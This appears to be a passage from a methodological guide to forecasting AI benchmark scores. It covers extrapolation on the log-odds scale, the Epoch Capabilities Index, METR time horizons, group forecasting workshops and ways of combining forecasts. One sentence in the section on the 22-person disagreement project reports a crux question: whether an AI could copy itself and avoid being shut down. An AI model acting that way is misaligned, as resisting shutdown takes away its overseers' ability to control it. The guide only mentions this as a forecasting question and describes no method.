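Between them, the models had solved 57% of the problems, the same share that later proved sound. The two sets may not match exactly, since a model might occasionally give the answer listed in a faulty key. But many of the problems that seemed too hard were probably broken. When repeated attempts by many models stop producing new solutions, an organiser should have somebody check a sample of the unsolved problems before treating them as hard.

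Epoch AI's own extrapolation had the same weakness. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extended benchmark trends to the end of the decade and projected that FrontierMath scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. The record on the new version of FrontierMath passed 70% in time, but that score was probably unreachable on the earlier version, which the projection was about.

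### Allowing for jumps

The log-odds lines starting at 2% and 18.7% differ only in whether they include the jump from o3. That jump added 2.4 to the log-odds, more than twice the gain during the rest of the year. Extending the line from 2% therefore assumes another jump of that size in 2026, while extending the line from 18.7% assumes none.

Instead of choosing between them, a forecaster can give the jump a probability. Say that it is 30%, and that the result will scatter around whichever line applies with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. Both numbers are judgments, because two scores can't show how much records scatter. A spreadsheet can then draw 10,000 random outcomes, 30% of them around the higher line, and sort them:

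| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 10% chance of a lower score | Median | 10% chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of a jump | 52% | 67% | 80% |
| 30% chance of a jump | 55% | 73% | 97% |

Allowing for a jump raises the median by only 6 points but the top of the interval by 17. Averaging the two lines instead would have given a single estimate in the eighties, which is one of the less likely outcomes under these assumptions.

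### Predicting from compute and from other benchmarks

Epoch AI observes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a single benchmark rarely has a long record of scores to extrapolate from. Researchers have looked for longer trends behind the scores.

One possible predictor is training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. David Owen tested it in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, his predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. For individual tasks, the average error was 18 points. Errors on single tasks partly cancel out in an average, so forecasts for a broad benchmark deserve more confidence than forecasts for a narrow one.

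Developers get different amounts of ability from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) accounts for these differences by using the scores of about 100 public models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can summarise most of the differences between them. A forecaster can then use a model's position on those factors to predict its score on a new task.

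Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) applied similar ideas to AI agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods on 38 earlier models, then used one that predicts a model's Elo rating (a measure of how often people prefer its answers to those of other models) from its release date, and its benchmark score from that rating. They forecast that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, about 6 points above the actual record of 80.9%. They had warned that the forecast might be too low because it ignored the extra computing power that newer models use while answering.

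### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is the most developed of these pooled measures. It combines 59 benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of a model m on a benchmark b:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, without using dates or compute.

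Rearranging the formula gives ln(x / (1 − x)) = α(C − D). If capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds of a benchmark score, which is the best argument for using the log-odds scale. The slope, α, also shows how quickly scores will approach the maximum. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. At 14 points a year, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and about 11 months on ARC-AGI.

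In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used the index to make a forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The top ECI was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so her median for the end of 2026 was 169. On Epoch AI's curve for FrontierMath, 169 corresponded to about 85% on Tiers 1–3. She expected the real score to be a little lower, perhaps 80%, because progress would probably slow near saturation. But the S-shaped curve already includes that slowing, so lowering the figure again makes sense only if the ceiling is below 100%.

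Her reasoning implies a gain of about 2.1 in the log-odds in a year, roughly twice the gain on the line from 18.7%. The index helps explain the difference. Epoch AI later gave o3 an ECI of 147, while its trend line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was at 141 in late December 2024. If the version OpenAI announced that month was as good as the one it released in April, the announced version was about five months ahead of the trend, and a line that starts from such an unusually good model will be too flat. Starting in late November 2024 makes the line too steep, because the best model released by then was almost four points below the trend.

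Cotra's forecast of general capability, an ECI of 169 at the end of the year, looks good. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in mid-September. The trend line, fitted only to models released up to June, gives 165.8 for the same week and 169.9 for the end of the year. But the conversion she used to turn an ECI into a FrontierMath score was wrong, because Epoch AI had fitted the curve to a faulty test. It would have given a model with an ECI of 162 a score of about 70%, whereas Claude Fable 5, which has that ECI, had already scored 87% on the new FrontierMath in June.

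Epoch AI's method for calculating the trend's interval is a good example for step 5. Epoch AI recalculates the index 500 times from resampled data, fits a new trend line each time and adds the scatter of individual models around that line. The 90% interval for the end of 2026 runs from 166 to 176. This interval covers only uncertainty about the index, so an interval for a single benchmark has to be wider to allow for scatter around the benchmark's own curve.

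The index also moves when no new model has appeared, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together and each new result can shift the others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 about two weeks later. Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian method on 4 November, according to its *Our latest work*. Anyone who writes a question about the ECI should say which version will settle it.

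### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is a length of time, so it has no ceiling at 100%, and forecasters extend its plain logarithm. If the horizon is H₁ at time t₁ and doubles every d months, then

H(t) = H₁ × 2^((t − t₁)/d)

The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, d. In its first paper on the measure, in March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using more tasks and a revised method, it estimated about 4.3 months for models released since 2023.

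When Cotra made her forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. It was released in November 2025, just over 13 months before the end of 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months from that release, it would reach 18 hours by the end of 2026. If it doubled every 4.3 months, it would reach 40 hours. Cotra's median of 24 hours falls between these estimates and implies a doubling time of 5.7 months.

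The ECI provides a rough check on which is more realistic. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, in line with METR's revised figure. At the pace before 2024, about 8 points a year, it would double every seven and a half months. The relation between the two measures may have changed since the launch, and they aren't fully independent, because METR's horizons are now among the index's 59 inputs.

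### When the pace changes

The longer doubling time came from a period that included years of slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also estimates that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A later analysis divided the models by type instead of by date and found that ECI scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

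This is the other reason Todd gives for his slow forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two trends, and progress then stayed on the faster one. The midpoint wasn't always a bad choice, though. In December 2024 the top ECI score was 142.7, for OpenAI's o1. Growth of 6 points a year would have taken it to 149 by the end of 2025, and growth of 14 to 157. The record was 155, two points below the faster forecast and two above the midpoint of 153.

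Epoch AI tested how well eight kinds of curve predict four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some point, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. On three of the measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's horizon, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other.

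An organiser can run the same test on a small scale by hiding the last six months of scores and seeing which method would have predicted them. In Epoch AI's test, however, several of the accelerating curves did almost as well as the two lines, so the data weren't enough to determine how fast later progress would be. A change of pace also shows up clearly only after enough new models have followed it, which is why the report appeared 19 months after the first reasoning models. Until then, it is better to project scores at both paces and give each a probability, as with the jump.

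### Benchmarks that developers aim for

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's test, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. On that benchmark, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. Progress did accelerate on the other three measures, which mostly cover mathematics and programming. A program can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. Still, a forecaster should hesitate to apply the faster pace to a benchmark whose answers only people can judge.

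Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper of that name, acknowledges that a single number for capability hides such differences. GPT-6 Astra has a general ECI of 166, but its ECI is 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. With the slope implied by Cotra's forecast, the four extra points in mathematics would raise an expected FrontierMath score from 85% to about 91%. The organiser should therefore use the index for the benchmark's subject where one exists.

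Developers may also train on the test itself, which would make scores rise faster than ability. FrontierMath allows a partial check because OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 old problems in Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI holds back the rest. In those tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. The numbers of problems are small and neither difference is statistically significant, so these results are not good evidence that access to the solutions helped.

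Even when developers aim for a benchmark, its record may rise slowly. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first in its announcements and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Yet the SWE-bench Verified record rose only from 71.7% to 80.9% in 2025, a gain of 0.51 in log-odds. That is less than half of FrontierMath's gain from 18.7%. With a ceiling of 90%, the gain becomes 0.82, so faulty problems explain only part of the slowness.

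If the last sound problems on a test are much harder than the rest, as they may be, the record will flatten earlier than an S-shaped curve predicts. The share of problems that at least one model has solved gives some warning of this. On SWE-bench Verified, that share was 87% in Epoch AI's runs, 6 percentage points above the record at the end of 2025. On the old FrontierMath, it was 57% in October 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro's record the following March was 7 points lower. For a forecast a few months ahead, this share is a more realistic upper limit than 100%, though a new kind of model can raise it suddenly.

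## Running a forecasting workshop

A trend line through past scores leaves out most of what people know about a benchmark, such as which models are about to be released and whether the test has faults. A workshop can gather that knowledge in an hour or two.

In spring 2019 a small group met online to forecast three questions from a Metaculus site devoted to AI. The organiser had a grant from BERI, a charity that supports work on existential risk, and was developing a group forecasting format with Ben Goldhaber. The questions were about training compute, but the format also suits benchmarks. *AI Forecasting online workshop*, a call for volunteers for another session on 17 May, reports that about 20 people had already tried the format, from superforecasters to undergraduates, and had generally found it effective and fun. This doesn't show that it made their forecasts more accurate.

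The agenda took 63 minutes:

| Minutes | Step | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Everyone silently lists what is unclear about the question | Quiet people's doubts get onto the list too |
| 5 | The group goes through the list | Everyone forecasts the same thing |
| 2 | Everyone privately writes a first estimate or a range | Each opinion exists before others can influence it |
| 3 | The group shares its first estimates | People see where they disagree |
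| 30 | Everyone writes in one shared document, under set headings | Nobody has to wait for a turn to speak |
| 15 | The group discusses the points with the most votes | Talk goes to what matters most |
| 5 | Everyone updates, shares a final estimate and posts it on Metaculus with brief reasons | Others can check the forecast later |

Almost half of the workshop is silent writing. In a 30-minute discussion among eight people, each person can speak for less than four minutes on average, but all eight can write for the full 30. They can also answer one another in the document. Participants typed "+1" beside a point to vote for it, and used other tags to mark points they wanted answered or facts they needed looked up.

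### The three compute questions

The group had to say whether, by 2024, there would be any two-year interval in which the largest training run failed to double. The other two questions replaced doubling with 8-fold and 32-fold growth, so a yes to any of the three meant a slowdown.

The participants raised six ambiguities. They agreed, for example, that a training run counts from its first public announcement and that compute spent searching for a good design doesn't count. They then wrote under six headings.

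**Outside views** asks for similar past cases whose frequencies can serve as a starting estimate. Somebody counted five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018:

| Growth in two years | Periods that reached it | Periods that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 of 5 | 20% |
| 10 times | 3 of 5 | 40% |
| 32 times | 1 or 2 of 5 | 60–80% |

Another participant asked whether they should instead count five-year periods that contain a slow two-year interval. Nobody replied, but the objection was right. The table gives the chance that one particular interval is slow, while the questions asked about any interval in almost five years. If that time held just two independent intervals, the chance of at least one failure to double would be 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The chance of at least one failure to reach tenfold growth would be 64%, and for 32-fold growth it would be between 84% and 96%. None of these percentages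 is very reliable, because the five past periods overlap and amount to three separate cases at most. Every first estimate for the doubling question that was given as a single number was between 10% and 30%, which suggests that people had used the table's 20% without adjusting it.

For **Factorisations**, people break the question into parts that are easier to estimate. One participant guessed that hardware performance per dollar and spending on the largest run would each double every year. Together these give fourfold growth in the run's compute each year, or 16-fold in two years. On this reasoning, the chance of less than 8-fold growth over two years should be below 50%, and the chance of less than 32-fold growth should be above 50%.

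**Uncertainties** is for whatever makes the forecast vary most, especially facts somebody could find out. The group started a list of organisations that might spend more than $20 million on one experiment, and asked how often the record had been broken (about once a year).

Under **scenarios and inside views**, participants consider how the future might differ from the past. For example, the most valuable new experiments might need more data instead of more compute, or developers might spread their compute over many experiments.

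Organisers can ask participants what would change their minds. One participant expected growth to slow, but would have reconsidered if AI experiments had started to produce a lot of economic value. The organiser can use an answer like this to decide when to ask for a new forecast.

**Meta** is for comments on the workshop itself. Someone wanted to know how to stop the chat program from beeping.

These are the estimates that people recorded, for failing to grow 2, 8 and 32 times:

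| Participant | First estimates | Final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20%, 60%, 85% | 25%, 60%, 90% |
| B | 30–65%, 60–85%, 70–92% | None |
| C | 25%, 40%, 60% | None |
| D | 30%, 50%, 80% | 20% (one figure, presumably for doubling) |
| E | 20%, 40%, 60% | None |
| F | 10%, 50%, 90% | None |
| G | 50% for 8 times only | None |
| H | None | 14%, 40%, 80% |

The three probabilities in each set have to rise from left to right, because a run that fails to double has also failed to grow 8 times, and one that fails to grow 8 times has also failed to grow 32 times. Everyone passed this check, which takes a few seconds and catches people who have misread "fail to grow" as "grow".

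Together, the three answers also give one forecast of how much the record will grow in the slowest two-year interval. Participant A's final answers imply a 25% chance that it grows by a factor of less than 2 in that interval, a 35% chance of 2 to 8, a 30% chance of 8 to 32, and a 10% chance of 32 or more.

### How the compute questions turned out

Metaculus ran the questions on a separate site. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) gives only average scores for a series of questions on such a site, but two of the three can be answered from other published figures.

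Training compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. According to Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used*, the record in January 2022 was about 13,500. The workshop's figure for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from late 2017, was about 1,800, so the record in January 2020 was at least that high and grew at most 7.5-fold in the next two years. If these estimates are right, the answer to both the 8-fold and the 32-fold question is yes.

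The doubling question depends on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, unveiled in January 2019. Participants thought it had used 10,000 to 25,000 petaflop/s-days. If so, the record grew by at most 35% in the following three years, and the answer is yes again. But in Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), the community gave a 70% chance that some run would pass 6 × 10²³ operations, about 7,000 petaflop/s-days, by the end of 2019, and the question resolved "no". If that resolution was correct, the AlphaStar estimate was too high. In that case, the record grew by a factor of 1.9 to 7.5 from January 2020 to January 2022, which doesn't settle whether it ever failed to double.

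One participant took the AlphaStar figure as reassurance that tenfold growth a year was "holding up so far". If a workshop relies on one number to judge the recent trend, someone should check that number during the 30 minutes of writing.

The factorisation estimated average growth very well. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts the growth for notable models at 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Yet participant C, who had proposed fourfold growth, gave only a 40% chance that any two-year interval would show less than 8-fold growth, and one did. The record rose in uneven jumps, so the average pace was a poor guide to the slowest two years. Benchmark records also jump, so a group that agrees on the yearly pace can still be badly wrong about a particular date.

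Only participant A provided two complete sets of estimates. A raised the estimate on the 32-fold question from 85% to 90%, which lowered the Brier score for that question from 0.023 to 0.010, and kept the 8-fold estimate the same. On the doubling question, participants A and D changed their estimates in opposite directions. These results are not enough to tell whether the workshop helped.

### The same agenda for a benchmark

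Suppose eight people are forecasting scores on the 68 research problems of FrontierMath Erdős. Each person fills in a grid with the chance that a system will have solved at least 10%, 25% and 50% of the open problems by the end of 2027 and by the end of 2028. The check used on the compute estimates now applies to both dates and thresholds, since the chance can't fall when the date moves later or rise when the threshold goes up.

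| Minutes | Step |
|---|---|
| Two days before | The organiser sends out the resolution criteria, the scores so far and the list of problems that already have solutions |
| 3 | Everyone lists remaining ambiguities |
| 5 | The group settles what it can, and the judge rules on the rest |
| 5 | Everyone fills in the grid on a private form |
| 5 | The organiser shows all the grids at once, without names, and points out contradictions |
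| 30 | Everyone writes under the headings |
| 15 | The group discusses the points with the most votes, starting with one that explains the widest gap between grids |
| 10 | Everyone fills in a new grid privately and adds a sentence on what changed |

This takes 73 minutes, because six probabilities take longer to write down than one.

For outside views, the group can look at how scores on other hard tests changed once AI could solve a few per cent of the problems. On FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, the record scores then rose very fast. People had already solved the problems in both tests, so these examples probably make a set of open problems look easier than it is. Somebody should also look for tests on which scores stayed near zero, because these are easier to forget.

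A simple way to forecast a score is to multiply the share of problems within the model's reach by its chance of solving such a problem in one attempt. If 40% are within reach and the model solves half of those, it scores 20%. Participants whose forecasts differ can then find out whether they disagree about how much of the mathematics the model can do or about how well it will do with the $300 budget and single attempt that Epoch AI allows.

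The group might list as uncertainties how many new models will appear before the deadline and whether Epoch AI will test them all. One scenario is that mathematicians solve the easier problems first and leave a harder set behind. When asked "What would change your mind?", a participant might describe a system that solves ten of the 68 problems on a larger budget.

The organiser also has to decide when to show a trend extrapolation. Participants need the past scores from the start, but an extrapolation also gives them a forecast. If all eight see it before making their own estimates, they may only make small adjustments to it. It is better to show the extrapolation together with the participants' first grids, as a ninth opinion.

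### When discussion helps

The two private estimates in this agenda only make sense if discussion can improve a forecast, but it can also make one worse. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, tested this with 4,000 people in groups of 20, each group estimating one quantity. In half of the groups, members chatted online for three minutes. In the other half, they saw only one another's numbers and revised their own several times. The average estimate improved in 54% of the groups that talked and 45% of those that exchanged numbers, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from 50%.

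The groups that talked did much better when most members had started on the same side of the average as the true answer (above 43%, for instance, if the average was 43% and the true answer was 50%). Discussion improved the average in 69% of these groups, but in only 40% of those where the majority had started on the wrong side. In groups that exchanged numbers, the majority's starting side made little difference.

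Becker and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose one person in the group has more influence than the rest. Then

average after discussion = C × H + (1 − C) × L

H is the influential person's first estimate, L is the average of everyone else's, and C is that person's share of the influence. For example, in a group of eight forecasting the record score on a benchmark, seven average 40% (L) and a talkative eighth says 64% (H), so the group's average is 43%. If the eighth person has 30% of the influence (C) rather than an eighth, the average moves to 47%. This reduces the error if the record turns out to be 50%, but triples it if the record is 41%.

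Talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones. Groups were significantly more likely to improve when the most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group average as the correct answer. Any member may become the most influential, so the chance that this person moves the group toward the correct answer is about the share of members whose initial estimates were on that side.

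On many benchmarks, most people expect steady progress and a few expect a jump. Those few pull the average forecast above what the majority expect. If the jump comes, the score will be above the average while most forecasts are below it, and discussion will usually have made the average less accurate. The organiser can't know in advance whether the jump will come, but can stop one person from dominating the discussion. Becker and colleagues suggest having everyone contribute equally, or splitting a large group into small overlapping ones.

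The participants were anonymous strangers who had three minutes to talk. Colleagues who know the subject and have half an hour might learn more from one another, but differences in rank and reputation can also give one person even more influence.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed for forecasting, prevents a talkative person from dominating the group. Experts send their estimates to a facilitator, who returns an anonymous summary, sometimes with the reasons behind the most extreme answers. The experts then revise their estimates, usually over two or more rounds, and the facilitator combines the final answers with equal weights.

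Reviews of the Delphi method are favourable. *BARD* (2020) cites a 1999 review that found that, for short-term forecasts and estimates of quantities, Delphi generally did better than both free discussion and the combined first-round answers. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, also reports that Delphi beats unstructured methods, but notes that the extra rounds take more time and lead people to drop out. The experiments that Becker and colleagues examined gave less consistent results. Exchanging only numbers, which they regard as a minimal form of Delphi, improved the average in 61% of cases in earlier experiments and in 45% of cases in their own. A Delphi round that also shares reasons might do better.

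Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues used Delphi for their research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress* (a different paper from the survey of machine learning researchers with the same main title). They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 finished the second round. The experts rated research questions and methods but made no forecasts, so there is no accuracy to measure. At the same completion rate, an organiser who wants ten complete sets of estimates needs to invite about 27 people.

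IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each person researches the question and gives a private estimate. The group then sees and discusses everyone's estimates, each person privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator combines the second estimates. Like Delphi, IDEA collects estimates privately, but it lets people question one another directly. The 2019 agenda follows the same order in an hour. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Hemming and colleagues among the evidence that structured protocols can help teams of forecasters, though none of this evidence comes from AI benchmarks.

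That paper's own experiment used AI models as the forecasters. Each model received the others' forecasts and updated its own once. The paper tentatively concludes that this may improve accuracy when the models differ from one another. Giving the models extra information about the questions did not help, which surprised the researchers.

An organiser could also bring AI into a human meeting. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) tested AI helpers that join a small group's discussion as it forecasts sports results. The helpers improved accuracy on which team would win, but apparently not on whether a total would be over or under a given number. The researchers hypothesise that helpers are useful when people already understand the question and useless when people are largely guessing. The participants liked the helpers, and 89% thought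 that businesses would want them for forecasting, but this approval is weak evidence of accuracy.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much longer, bringing together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. According to the institute's report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

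The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams.
4. Each team read another team's written arguments and could revise its forecasts again.

Each team wrote a rationale, a summary of the main arguments its members had made for higher and lower forecasts. Hadshar, who summarised the rationales on AI timelines with the institute, quotes one that is a good model for a workshop because someone who missed the discussion can still weigh the reason for the disagreement. Some of the team's members expected advanced AI within ten years and others much later. According to the rationale, they disagreed because the first group was projecting from the previous year or two, while the second was looking at 75 years of over-optimistic predictions.

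One team made a less useful argument on a question about the most expensive AI training run. It argued for a lower figure because that run might be secret, but a reader pointed out that the question didn't require the run to be public. Participants in the 2019 workshop had also got stuck on whether unannounced experiments would become known.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, over four months, neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views on the main questions, even though both had an incentive to share their best arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster expected a system that met the tournament's definition of advanced AI in 2060, and the median expert expected one in 2046. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered that question, so even a tournament of 169 people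 can produce few forecasts on any one topic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on questions that have resolved, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. A median can improve accuracy even when forecasters never talk to each other, so to measure what the discussion added, the institute would have needed a similar group that never discussed the questions.

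### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project on a single disagreement. In April and May 2023, it recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, the two sides read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

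| Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by only about five percentage points, and discussion may not have caused the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

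Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute also asked the participants for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. Progress in many AI capabilities was not a strong crux.

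We can't yet say which side's forecasts were better, because most of the short-term questions resolve in 2030. The result is also a poor guide to benchmark workshops. Forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 depend on people's whole view of how the world changes, while forecasts of next year's record depend more on facts that one member can look up for the others. Discussion should therefore change benchmark forecasts more, though this is a guess. If a workshop on next year's score ended with two camps as far apart as they began, at least one camp would probably be ignoring evidence.

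### A session with one score per group

Short sessions can be much looser. *Propel AI hands-on session* (Potts, 2025) set out a plan for small groups at Stanford on 11 April 2025. Each group listed its members' areas of expertise and recalled predictions they had got right and wrong. The group then tasted two chocolates and had to agree which of the maker's descriptions matched each one. The tasting is a useful warm-up because the organiser can reveal the answer straight away, and people see whether the most confident taster was right.

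The groups then considered claims about AI, such as that an AI-written novel would be on the *New York Times* bestseller list by 2028. Each claim came with a few pieces of evidence. A group could reword the claim before giving it one score from 0 to 100.

The single group score is the plan's weak point. Without a record of what each member thought before and after the discussion, readers can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. Scores also aren't comparable between groups that reword a claim differently. The plan set aside the last 15 minutes to collect every claim and score for later assessment, but the handout has no results.

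### Signs that a workshop is going wrong

The easiest fault to miss is that everyone follows the first speaker. For example, the private estimates might centre on 45%, the first speaker might say 70%, and the final estimates might fall mostly between 65% and 70%. The speaker may have had excellent evidence, but then the others should be able to cite it in the sentence they write about what changed. If they can't, they probably anchored on the number. Showing all the first estimates at the same time prevents most of this. In 2019 people entered them in a shared document, where slower writers could read faster writers' answers before giving their own.

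Arguments about definitions can use up a session. The 2019 agenda allowed eight minutes for definitions, but participants were still raising doubts later on about what would count. These arguments feel productive, so a facilitator should watch for a group that is still having them when the private estimates are due. The organisers of the 2019 workshop later tried to settle definitions in advance. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced a dictionary of AI terms for forecasting questions, a council of AI researchers to help resolve them, and a database of 76 questions with detailed resolution conditions. Organisers of a single workshop can get most of the benefit by sending out the rules two days early.

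Even a careful handout can contain a definition problem. One of the Stanford claims compared the number of software engineers in 2028 with the 26.9 million employed in 2023, but the evidence below it listed 26.9 million as the 2022 figure. A group could easily spend ten minutes debating which year was right or, worse, miss the discrepancy.

The most damaging mistake in a workshop is to end without collecting final estimates. At the 2019 workshop, seven people gave first estimates but only two recorded final ones, even though the agenda reserved five minutes for this. Discussions overrun and take time from the last item on the agenda. The facilitator should stop the discussion ten minutes before the end, even if it is unfinished, and wait until everyone has submitted a form.

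### How little evidence there is

There is almost no direct evidence on workshops for forecasting benchmark scores. The 2019 group forecast compute and produced two usable before-and-after comparisons. The two long projects dealt mainly with catastrophes, and the controlled experiments with general quantities. The closest thing to a track record is a series of AI questions, described by Prieto, that Metaculus ran on a separate site in late 2019 and early 2020. A mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged a logarithmic score of 1.77 on its 11 numerical questions, compared with 0.70 in a later public tournament (higher is better on Metaculus' version of the score). But the two sets of questions were different, and the scores aren't broken down by whether forecasters had attended a workshop.

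One organiser can't run enough questions to test whether discussion improves forecasts. If discussion improves the average forecast 54% of the time, as in Becker and colleagues' experiment, an organiser would need about 1,200 separate questions to have a good chance of distinguishing that rate from 50%. Eight people answering the same question count as one case. Organisers could reach that number by pooling their records, if each keeps every participant's first and final estimates and publishes both once the question resolves.

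## Combining the estimates and revising them

A workshop or survey produces forecasts that differ, and most readers want just one. The standard methods for combining them usually give similar central estimates but can give very different intervals.

### Four ways to combine five forecasts

Suppose five people forecast the record score on a benchmark at the end of next year. If we treat each forecast as a bell curve, it also gives a chance that the record will reach 50%:

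| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval | Chance of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 27–43% | 1% |
| B | 40% | 32–48% | 5% |
| C | 45% | 35–55% | 26% |
| D | 60% | 50–70% | 90% |
| E | 75% | 60–90% | 98% |

A, B and C expect steady progress, while D and E expect a jump.

The simplest method is to take the middle value of each column: lower end, median and upper end. A second method is to average each column. Statisticians call this averaging the quantiles. A quantile is the score that a forecaster thinks the result has a given chance of not exceeding.

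A third method averages the whole distributions. For each score x, the organiser averages the chances that the five people give to a record of x or lower:

F(x) = (F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)) / n

The combined interval runs from the score where this average reaches 10% to the score where it reaches 90%.

The fourth method is the geometric mean of odds. The organiser converts each probability p into odds, o = p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root:

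o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The result converts back into a probability as o/(1 + o). Doing this at every score gives a whole distribution. For our five forecasters, the methods give:

| Method | Median | 80% interval | Chance of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 45% | 35–55% | 26% |
| Average of quantiles | 51% | 41–61% | 55% |
| Average of distributions | 47% | 32–76% | 44% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 48% | 40–55% | 38% |

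The four medians are within six points of each other, but averaging the distributions gives an interval more than twice as wide as any of the others, and the only one that contains E's central estimate of 75%. Averaging the quantiles gives an interval about as wide as the typical forecaster's own, however much the forecasters disagree. The geometric mean of odds gives an interval narrower than any of the five forecasters' own, because A gives almost no probability to high scores and E gives almost none to low ones.

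Averaging the distributions amounts to picking one of the five people at random and believing that person. If all five were well calibrated, the combined interval would be too wide and would contain the answer too often. But people's intervals on AI questions are often too narrow, so it is safer to err toward a wide one.

The geometric mean of odds is also more sensitive to extreme forecasts than the ordinary mean. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of odds of about 3.2%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. In our example, the same change by A would lower the group's probability of a score of 50% or more from 38% to 28%, and a forecast of 0% from A would lower it to 0%. Giving A this much influence improves the group's forecast if A knows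 something, but causes a serious error if A is just overconfident.

Adamczewski didn't use the geometric mean of odds on the 2023 survey of AI researchers because, in almost any year, many of the respondents' fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1. Capping extreme forecasts first can avoid this problem, but the result then depends largely on the cap. He found that the ordinary mean of the survey's answers was close to the geometric mean of odds with forecasts capped at roughly 10% and 90%. He eventually chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it improved on the mean.

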